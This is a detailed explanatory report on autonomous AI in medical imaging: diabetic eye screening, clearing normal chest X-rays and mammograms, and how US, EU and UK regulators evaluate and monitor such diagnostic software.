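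The reference standard was stricter than an expert's opinion of the pictures the software analysed. Certified photographers took stereo images covering more than twice as much of the retina as those pictures, along with scans that measure swelling. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's results. The researchers had both a grade and a software result for 819 patients.

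| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 173 | 65 |
| Cleared | 25 | 556 |

The published sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% differ slightly from these counts because they come from a statistical model, which corrects the specificity for the trial's deliberate recruitment of patients with poorly controlled diabetes. Both figures exceeded the goals set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below 85%. The formal test required only convincing evidence that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%.

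The software did better on sight-threatening disease. It flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed such disease, and 47 of 51 when the researchers also counted swelling visible only on the scans. It gave no result for 33 of 852 patients (3.9%) because their images were too poor, and ten of those 33 had more than mild retinopathy.

### Why was autonomy acceptable here?

IDx-DR checks for one condition in a narrowly defined group of people. The trial excluded anyone with persistent visual symptoms, who should see a specialist anyway. IDx-DR's mistakes are relatively easy to correct, since a false alarm leads only to an eye examination and the next yearly test will often catch a mild case that was missed. If the software rejects a patient's images, the clinic can refer the patient to a specialist.

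The maker also accepts contractual liability for the software's errors, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls exceptional.

Perhaps the best argument for autonomy was that so few patients were being examined. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as recommended. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had found between 33% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. If 100 patients have retinopathy, half of them see an ophthalmologist, and the ophthalmologist finds 73% of those cases, about 37 patients are diagnosed. Software with a sensitivity of 87% would flag 87 if all 100 had the test at their usual practice. The sensitivities come from different studies, and flagged patients still have to keep their appointment with the specialist, but the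 difference is large enough that the software would still lead to more diagnoses even if these estimates were considerably off.

### Eye screening outside the trial

Rejecting a poor image avoids a false all-clear, but it can leave a patient who can't travel to a specialist without a diagnosis. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses using Google's deep-learning system in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses had previously sent photographs to a specialist and waited up to ten weeks for an answer, while the software could in principle reply within ten minutes. But nurses often took the photographs in poorly lit rooms, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients without a result had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong in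 the picture.

A later Thai study by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, had better results. It followed 7,651 patients in the national screening programme until March 2020, and the system was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. Regional specialists reviewed every image as a precaution, so the study supports the system's accuracy but did not test its use without human review.

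Most evidence for newer products comes from their makers. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) combine three prospective studies of AEYE-DS, covering more than 1,200 patients. Several of these researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 trial, at eight American practices, of a version of IDx-DR that uses a cheaper handheld camera and one image per eye. Digital Diagnostics, the renamed maker of IDx-DR, paid for the trial and was right to test the system again with the new camera.

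These trials measured agreement with expert graders, not how many people kept their sight. But autonomous screening seems to reach more patients. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites ACCESS, a randomised trial in which autonomous screening raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays

A chest X-ray can show dozens of conditions, so declaring it normal is a much broader decision. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, was the first product with a CE mark for doing this without a doctor. *AI Enters the Radiology Department* describes it as a computer vision system that checks for 75 abnormalities. If it finds none, it writes the report. Otherwise, it sends the image to a radiologist. Oxipit evaluates the system at each clinic, on the clinic's own X-rays, before letting it work unsupervised.

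*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of such systems. The table shows six of these studies, with percentages calculated from the review's counts.

| X-rays from | Abnormal X-rays wrongly cleared | Share of abnormal X-rays | Share of all cleared X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 10 of 1,100 | 0.9% | 7.7% |
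| British hospitals and general practices | 3 of 500 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Dutch hospitals | 18 of 225 | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| South Korean health checks | 18 of 650 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Indian general population | 1,011 of 3,033 | 33.3% | 0.1% |
| Moscow preventive screening | 290 of 260,348 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet 99.9% of its all-clears were right because almost everyone was healthy. The Danish system missed fewer than 1% but cleared only 130 of 1,529 X-rays, too few to save radiologists much work.

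The review concludes that autonomous sorting is ready for clinical use. It emphasizes the Moscow study, which some of the same researchers carried out, but that study's figures are questionable. The study reports no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays and classes 45% of all its X-rays as abnormal, although the review puts the usual range at 1% to 20%. It may have counted every X-ray the software passed to a radiologist as abnormal. If only 10% were really abnormal, the same 290 misses would be 0.5% of them, five times the share in the table.

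The most useful comparison with radiologists comes from *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024), which tested a commercial AI tool on old X-rays from four Danish hospitals. The radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of 87.2% for X-rays with a significant abnormality, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*. The software could clear 24.5% of the unremarkable X-rays when its threshold was set to miss 0.1% of those with a significant abnormality, and 47.1% when it was set to miss 1%.

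The software's misses were more serious than the radiologists', although these figures make it look much safer. When the researchers set the software to about the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, its rate of critical misses was 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists, according to HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest X-ray*. Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists taking the patient's circumstances into account. They may leave a harmless old scar out of the report, which counts as a miss, but look hard for a tumour in a patient who is coughing blood. Plesner concludes that software has to be more sensitive than radiologists before it can replace their reports, and wants a prospective test before widespread use.

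### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In September 2026, Vara became the first company with a CE mark for software that reports screening mammograms as normal on its own. Radiologists still read every examination that the software does not class as clearly normal. In *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, Constantin (2026) reports that the certificate covers organised screening and excludes women with symptoms. Constantin also notes that the company's best-known study, PRAIM, tested a different use of the software. In PRAIM, radiologists remained responsible for all examinations, including those that Vara's CNNs had tagged as normal.

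PRAIM can still be used to estimate how many cancers would be missed if radiologists didn't read the examinations that the software tagged as normal. There were 262,055 of these, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of the women, or 1.7 per 10,000, which was 1.6% of all the cancers found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%. Radiologists using the software would still have found 16.7% more cancers than those working without it, compared with 17.6% more in the main analysis. Most of the gain in detection comes from the software's alerts on suspicious examinations, which would continue.

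Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged examination, so reading all of them twice to find the 45 cancers would take about 5,700 hours, or 126 hours per cancer. They also recalled 67 women without cancer for each woman with it, about twice the highest rate implied by the Dutch recall target. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably use those hours elsewhere.

The true loss may be somewhat larger, because the tags may have made radiologists less watchful. Among tagged examinations, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when at least one of the two readers used Vara's viewer and 2.3 when neither did. The difference is borderline statistically significant, and the two groups were not randomly assigned. At the higher rate, radiologists would have found about 61 cancers in the tagged examinations instead of 45.

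The estimate also assumes that the software keeps working as it did in the study. Vara says its monitoring system, ATMON, tracks equipment changes, recall rates and cancer detection at each site, and returns the site to full human reading if these measures move outside set limits. This should catch a sudden shift like the one in Scotland, but a slow rise in missed cancers is harder to detect because nobody reads the examinations in which they occur.

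### Where is it allowed?

Screening programmes have their own rules, which a CE mark does not override. According to Eisemann and colleagues, Germany's binding guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram. Vara does not expect programmes to adopt autonomous reading immediately. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. MedTech Dive reports that ATMON helped Vara meet this requirement, so oversight here can mean supervising the system instead of reading each image.

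Britain does not allow a network to decide alone on X-rays. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign off every report. These rules also cover mammograms, which are X-rays, but not retinal photographs, which don't use this kind of radiation.

In the United States, autonomous eye screening is well established, but the FDA has cleared no software to read mammograms without a doctor, according to the Brazilian company RT Medical. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA has given "breakthrough" status to a planned Aidoc product that would draft preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings. Breakthrough status does not permit Aidoc to sell the product.

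### Should doctors and networks handle different cases?

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of the Scripps Research Translational Institute argued in a 2025 editorial in *Radiology* that doctors and AI should have separate roles. In their view, working on the same image as an AI exposes doctors to automation bias and to its opposite, automation neglect, in which they ignore good advice. In one of their models, described in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, software handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

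In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, accurate predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, which supports this view. But radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with AI support, so shared reading can work. If software sorts the cases, separation also has the main weakness of deferral, because confident mistakes never reach a doctor.

Separation would also change the doctors' work. In PRAIM, removing the tagged examinations would have raised the share of women with detectable cancer among the rest from 6 to 14 per 1,000. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only difficult X-rays will tire faster and lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees will never acquire it. They suggest leaving some normal images in the worklist, which would reduce the saving in work.

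Rajpurkar thinks general systems are not yet ready to decide without a doctor. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, he says they should first be able to handle the range of tasks a senior trainee does, and suggests that independent bodies certify them.

### Diseases the network was not asked about

A doctor looking for retinopathy may also notice glaucoma, but IDx-DR cannot report it. In its trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software cleared six of them. It also cleared 13 of the 26 patients with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of blindness. It referred the rest for retinopathy, so any benefit to them from having these other signs examined was by chance.

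Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that only about two of the six had glaucoma, and reply that the evidence for screening is strong for retinopathy but not for these other diseases. A patient who would otherwise have had no eye examination is no worse off, but one who skips a full examination because the software found no retinopathy may be much worse off. Clinics therefore need to explain that the test checks for only one disease.

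That reply is less convincing for chest X-rays, where the report is supposed to cover everything. Nash and colleagues note that doctors have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, since changes expected in an old person with lung disease would be worrying in a young person. Even with a truly normal X-ray, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan, and a report based on the image alone won't include that advice. Nash and colleagues propose letting the doctor who ordered the X-ray ask for a radiologist's opinion.

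### Who is responsible, and can patients refuse?

The instructions for most radiology software make the doctor who uses it responsible for the result. Nash and colleagues doubt that this can apply when no doctor has seen the image, and describe an unresolved disagreement over whether the maker or the hospital should be responsible for mistakes. The IDx-DR contract shows that a maker can accept liability. Breast screening would be a harder case, because it is often unclear whether an interval cancer results from a mistake.

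Compensation also doesn't reveal errors. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software has cleared. This could work where errors are fairly common. At the British rate in the table, a sample of 1,000 cleared chest X-rays would contain about eight abnormal ones. At the rate in PRAIM, radiologists would have to read nearly 60,000 cleared mammograms to find ten cancers. A breast screening programme would therefore have to rely mainly on counting interval cancers.

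Patients may not want a machine to decide alone. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. They read European and British data protection law as giving patients the right to refuse a diagnosis made entirely by a machine. They recommend labelling such reports clearly and offering patients the option of a radiologist's reading. Hospitals could offer this as long as they still employ radiologists for cases the machine doesn't decide, but the time saved would depend on how many patients refused. The survey can't show how many would, since people who dislike the idea in general might still accept a machine's report if the alternative were a wait of several weeks.

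## What must makers prove before and after sale?

Few clinics can measure a network's errors before they buy it. The American College of Radiology (2026) told the FDA that most radiology practices, especially small ones, have to rely on the maker's assurances. Regulators decide how much evidence makers must provide for those assurances. Before sale, they require tests of accuracy, which a maker can often run on old images. After sale, they rely heavily on makers and doctors to report problems, although a missed disease may not be discovered for years.

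### Three routes to the American market

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has most often put AI products in class II, for moderate risk. Their makers usually apply through the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The FDA compares the two products' intended use, technology and performance test results.

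A new kind of product has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can submit a De Novo request, as the maker of IDx-DR did for autonomous eye screening. Competitors can then use a successful De Novo product as their predicate and need only a 510(k), as PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* explains. Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, need premarket approval, and their makers must support the application with clinical evidence.

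Substantial equivalence is a comparison between products, so it does not show that either helps patients. Older mammogram detection software, for instance, did not bring the benefit clinics expected.

### Detection, diagnosis and triage

The FDA also groups radiology software by its task, and the task determines what the maker has to test.

| Type | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Detection (CADe) | Marks suspicious places on an image |
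| Diagnosis (CADx) | Scores a finding that the doctor has pointed out |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Finds suspicious places and scores them |
| Triage (CADt) | Alerts staff to a scan that may need urgent attention |

Diagnostic and detection software with the same sensitivity can identify different numbers of cancers. Suppose 100 women have cancer and a radiologist points out 80 of the tumours to a diagnostic product. If the product scores 90% of those 80 as malignant, its sensitivity in the test is 90%, but it has identified only 72 of the 100 cancers. Detection software with a sensitivity of 90% would have marked 90 of them.

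Makers use two main kinds of test. In standalone testing, the maker runs the software on a set of images without a doctor's input and compares its output with a reference standard. In a reader study, several doctors read the same cases with and without the software, and the maker compares their accuracy. Twelve doctors reading 200 cases both ways would produce 4,800 readings, so these studies are expensive.

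Harrison.ai, an Australian company, argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that reader studies are costly and often don't reflect real practice. It supports a proposal to make standalone tests the main evidence, because doctors routinely check what the software suggests. The American College of Radiology also says that reader studies may matter less if makers can supply the software only to doctors qualified to read the images unaided.

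The experiments on automation bias are a strong reason to keep reader studies. In the study by Taib and colleagues, experienced readers missed cancers that the software left unmarked, even though they had found those cancers when reading without it. A standalone test would have recorded the software's misses but would not have shown that it also made the doctors worse. Short of a trial in a working clinic, a reader study is the only test that can show what doctors do with the software's mistakes, although, as Harrison.ai points out, the setting is artificial, with far more disease than usual and no patient at risk.

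### A petition to skip the review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt all four types of software from 510(k) review if the maker already had clearance for an earlier product. Triage products would have required an earlier triage clearance, while a clearance for any of the other three types would have covered all three. The maker would also have needed a plan for monitoring its products after sale and a training programme for users.

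The company based its argument on access. It says that software that checks chest X-rays for more than 100 findings is in routine use elsewhere, while AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. Its own nine American clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain scans. It also cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033.

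The outgoing Trump administration had already proposed in January 2021 to lift 510(k) review for some software, including CT products for detecting lung disease. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reports that the Biden administration dropped the plan.

If the FDA does not respond to an exemption petition within 180 days, the petition is legally considered granted, according to FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025). The FDA refused this petition on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the deadline. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports more than 45 public comments, most of which opposed the exemption.

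#### What the radiologists' societies said

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) opposed it outright. RSNA (2026) argued that software can miss a finding or delay a diagnosis without visibly malfunctioning. It also doubted that success with one product predicts success with another, because a network that reads mammograms well may be poor at finding lung nodules on CT.

The American College of Radiology neither supported nor opposed the petition as a whole, but set out conditions in case the FDA granted it. The College wanted the earlier clearance to be for the same type of software, a similar kind of image and comparable technology, so a clearance for a narrow CNN should not exempt a general-purpose foundation model. Otherwise, a company could obtain an easy clearance to exempt a product that would be harder to clear. The College also wanted makers to publish a summary of each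 exempted product, because the FDA's 510(k) summaries are now the main public source of information about these devices.

Members told the College that the exemption would shift the work of checking products to clinics, which receive no dedicated payment for it.

#### Why the FDA refused

In a 16-page reply, which Carey summarises in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA said that one clearance doesn't prove that a maker will use suitable methods for its next product. It reported that, over several years, it had put on hold every 510(k) application that it eventually cleared for one type of detection or diagnosis software, each time partly because of deficiencies in the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers had already obtained a clearance for similar software.

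Harrison.ai reads the same statistic as a sign that the FDA expects the wrong evidence. If every applicant fails to meet a requirement at first, the requirement may well be unclear or excessive, but the makers' tests may also have been poor. The published summaries of the letter don't give enough detail to tell which. Harrison.ai adds that some makers drop findings from a product to get it through review and that the FDA doesn't track this. If so, the number of refusals understates the effect of the review, whether that effect is good or bad.

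The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that users would readily notice changes in the device's performance, which is one of the agency's criteria for an exemption. A doctor often doesn't know whether the patient has the disease until after the software's mistake has led to a wrong diagnosis. With a screening mammogram, it may take a biopsy to find out whether an alarm was true or false.

The evidence supports the FDA on this point, at least for missed disease. Even a marked fall in sensitivity adds only a few missed cancers a year at one clinic, and fewer for a single radiologist. A sudden rise in false alarms is easier to see, but one in Scotland showed up in monthly figures rather than in individual images.

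### Changing the software after clearance

A 510(k) clearance covers the product as the FDA reviewed it, and a significant change normally requires a new submission. Developers of neural networks expect to retrain them, so in 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans. A maker submits the plan with its application and can later make the changes described in the plan without another review.

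The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and a further final version in August 2025, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has to cover three matters:

1. The changes the maker intends to make, such as retraining the network with images from another brand of scanner.
2. The method for making and testing each change, including the results the new version has to achieve.
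3. The risks of each change, and how the maker will control them.

A maker might, for example, commit to testing the retrained network on images from hospitals that supplied no training data, and to releasing it under the plan only if sensitivity and specificity stay above set limits. The plan for qXR-Detect, a chest X-ray product whose convolutional part may later be replaced by a transformer, works on this principle.

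These plans speed up improvements and require a maker to choose its tests before it knows the results. They don't help with changes the maker hasn't planned. The Scottish upgrade changed the mammography machine's software while the AI stayed the same, so a plan for updating the AI would not by itself have revealed the problem.

When the FDA refused the petition, it suggested that makers could use change control plans to achieve some of what Harrison.ai wanted. The company replied that the plans don't solve its main problem, the amount of evidence required for a product that covers many findings. RSNA wants the plans to be compulsory and hospitals to have a detailed record of every version and continued access to old ones. A hospital could then run the old and new versions on the same images to see whether an update caused a change.

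### What the FDA's unfinished guidance asks for

In January 2025 the FDA published broader draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), on what makers should submit and how they should manage a product throughout its life. It is still a draft, and MedTech Dive (2026) reported in April that FDA staff were considering the public comments. Taylor (2026) writes in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made the final version a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. It was on the FDA's lower-priority list the previous year.

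Even final FDA guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes. But makers have good reason to follow it, because they can learn from it what the agency's reviewers are likely to ask.

#### Subgroups and shortcuts

In the draft, the FDA recommends that makers report performance separately for relevant patient groups, clinical sites and imaging equipment. Patient groups can be defined by sex, age, race or severity of disease. If a clinic can choose between several thresholds, the maker should give results for each one.

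The agency also warns makers about shortcut learning, without using the term. Its examples include a dataset in which one scanner produced all the images of diseased patients, and photographs of melanomas that contain a ruler. If the test images have the same fault, the network can appear accurate because it recognizes the scanner or the ruler instead of the disease. Reviewers therefore want to know whether the test data are independent of the training data, for example whether they come from entirely different clinics.

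These recommendations address many of the failures researchers have found, but they leave the maker to decide how much evidence is enough. DLA Piper's *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (2025) notes that the FDA sets no methods or thresholds for bias testing. The main difficulty is that small groups give imprecise estimates. If software finds 450 of 500 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 87% to 92%. If it finds 9 of 10 cancers in a small group, its sensitivity is also 90%, but the interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, a maker needs about 138 people with the disease in every group it reports.

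#### Uncertainty

The FDA asks for confidence intervals with every performance estimate. The law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* also describes tests of repeatability and reproducibility, which measure how much the output varies when the maker repeats the analysis or changes the conditions.

A confidence interval describes how precisely the maker has measured a network's average performance. To defer doubtful cases to a doctor, the network needs a measure of uncertainty for each patient, which neither a confidence interval nor repeatability provides. For example, a network that gives a patient with cancer a score of 0.02 every time is perfectly repeatable but wrong.

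The FDA would like the public summary to describe the statistical confidence of the software's predictions, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It would also like the summary to name the class of model, such as a CNN, which many current summaries don't do.

#### Monitoring after sale

Monitoring is the weakest part of the draft. The FDA encourages every maker to submit a plan for tracking a product's performance in use and correcting problems, but according to King & Spalding, it generally doesn't require one for a 510(k), the route most AI products take. It may require one for a De Novo request or premarket approval. A new kind of product may therefore face a stricter requirement than a very similar one that comes later.

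The FDA may need new legal powers to expand its oversight of AI devices after sale. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has asked the agency to identify any it needs. In September 2025, the FDA also asked the public how best to measure the devices' performance in real use.

Products that write text pose a further problem because their errors are harder to count than wrong scores. The FDA appeared not to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026, and it published a discussion paper on such devices, FDA (2026), that August.

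### Europe's device rules and the AI Act

In the European Union, a maker needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. For all but the lowest-risk products, a notified body, which is an organisation designated by a national authority, must check the maker's evidence. Software that provides information for diagnosis is generally in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

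The maker has to carry out a clinical evaluation, which European guidance divides into three parts for diagnostic software. The maker shows first that the output is related to the disease, then that the software produces this output reliably from the images, and finally that the results are useful for the intended patients. A mammography company could use published research for the first part, standalone tests for the second, and a reader study or a trial for the third.

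A clinical evaluation doesn't always require a new trial. The maker may use published data, including data on another product if it can show the two are equivalent. After sale, it must keep the evaluation up to date and normally collects further clinical data as the product is used. It must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days.

Buyers may see little of this evidence. The Regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices, which excludes diagnostic software in the lower classes. The American system of 510(k) summaries is more open in this respect, despite the gaps in what makers report.

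#### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act classes medical AI as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, as is the case for most diagnostic software. Makers must manage risks, check that their data are suitable and representative, keep automatic logs and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Many of these duties overlap with the medical device rules, but the Act is more specific about data and human oversight.

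Article 14 requires makers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it isn't working properly, disregard its output and stop it. Makers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article names explicitly. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

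A hospital can give radiologists an override button and a course on automation bias without making them better at spotting the network's errors. The reader studies suggest this is a real danger. Makers could better demonstrate effective oversight by showing how often doctors correct the software when it is wrong, but Article 14 doesn't specify such a test.

The Act also doesn't require a doctor to read every image, and Vara relies on its monitoring system for oversight of its autonomous mammography software.

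European legislators agreed in May 2026 to keep medical devices in the high-risk group but to delay these duties until August 2028, a year later than the Act originally set. A separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 to revise the device rules included a plan to remove medical devices from the Act's direct high-risk duties, contrary to the May agreement. Until the high-risk duties apply, the Medical Device Regulation remains the main law on what makers of diagnostic software must prove.

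### In Britain, approval doesn't mean adoption

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices in the United Kingdom. Makers can sell software in Great Britain with a British UKCA mark or a CE mark, which the MHRA still accepts. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required makers to monitor devices in use there and report serious incidents. The agency is also working on an approach to generative AI, which its officials discussed with their American counterparts in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

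Approval allows a company to sell its product, but the UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on whether the NHS should use it for screening. The committee considers the whole programme, including overdiagnosis, the effect of false alarms, staffing and cost. A product can be accurate enough for a CE mark and still make a screening programme worse, for instance by sending more women to clinics that are already full.

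The committee has not recommended AI as a replacement for a reader in the national breast screening programme, and the EDITH trial is meant to provide the missing British evidence. Swedish results can't settle the question because British services have a different screening interval, different machines and different reading rules. In Scotland, Mia had a CE mark but needed new thresholds before its recall rate was plausible, which is a good reason to keep the decision to allow a system on the market separate from the decision to use it in screening.

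Outside screening, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which technologies to use. In 2023 it limited AI for chest X-rays in suspected lung cancer to research. In 2025 it allowed the use of four AI products for detecting fractures in urgent care while their makers collected more evidence. Missed fractures often come to light within days because the patient is still in pain, so collecting evidence during use is easier for these products than for lung cancer AI.

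### Does any regulator require calibrated probabilities?

None of these authorities has a general rule that a diagnostic score must match the observed frequency of disease. According to King & Spalding, the FDA asks makers in its draft to describe "any calibration of the model output". A maker that has not calibrated its model could presumably say so. The draft also mentions calibration procedures that users must perform regularly, but these are for keeping the device in working order.

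The European rules require suitable accuracy, and the AI Act will require makers to state which measures of accuracy they used. A maker could comply by reporting sensitivity, specificity and AUC, none of which measures calibration.

This is defensible for a product that displays only a mark or an alert, since nobody will read its internal score as a probability. It is a gap for products that show a score out of 100. Regulators can ask a maker that describes the number as a patient's risk to support that claim, but a maker can avoid this by calling it a "suspicion score", even though doctors may still read 90 as a 90% chance of disease. Regulators could close much of the gap by requiring makers to publish the observed rate of disease for each range of scores, along with the prevalence in the test population.

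### What have the rules achieved?

The FDA's review makes companies improve their applications, as the holds show, but it doesn't guarantee that they publish clinical evidence. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, examined 521 FDA-authorised AI devices. They found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%), and only 22 of the 521 had been through a randomised trial. Some of the 226 may have had good unpublished data, but a hospital choosing between products couldn't use it.

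Europe has a similar problem, though it has become smaller. *Artificial intelligence in radiology: 173 commercially available products and their scientific evidence* (Antonissen et al., 2025) found peer-reviewed studies for 66% of CE-marked products, up from 36% in an earlier survey. Most such research measures accuracy, and far less examines whether patients do better.

Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised in the United States had been the subject of 182 product recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of these recalls came within a year of authorisation. In a recall, the maker may correct the software or its instructions rather than remove the device from use.

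The early timing suggests that more thorough testing before sale could have revealed some of these faults. Recalls were also more common among devices without reported clinical validation, though those devices may have differed in other ways. The count includes machines with AI built in, and some of the faults were in the hardware. The other 890 devices may also have had faults, since a maker can correct a fault only after someone notices it.

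The FDA learns about faults mainly through MAUDE, a database that depends on manufacturers, hospitals and others to submit reports. The American College of Radiology considers it inadequate for radiology AI. A radiologist who disagrees with the software usually writes the correct diagnosis in the patient's report without filing a complaint, so the error never reaches the database. If the radiologist agrees with the software and both are wrong, nobody notices the error until the disease appears, and by then few people would connect it with the software.

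The College runs a registry that compares the performance of AI products across hospitals, and it wanted the FDA to make participation a condition of any exemption. RSNA proposed that doctors and hospitals should be able to report unexpected results directly to the FDA, alongside the makers. A registry is more promising for detecting missed cancers, because it can combine cases that look like isolated mistakes at each hospital. If software misses three extra cancers a year at each of 100 hospitals, no single hospital is likely to notice, but a registry that follows patients long enough would have 300 cases to examine.
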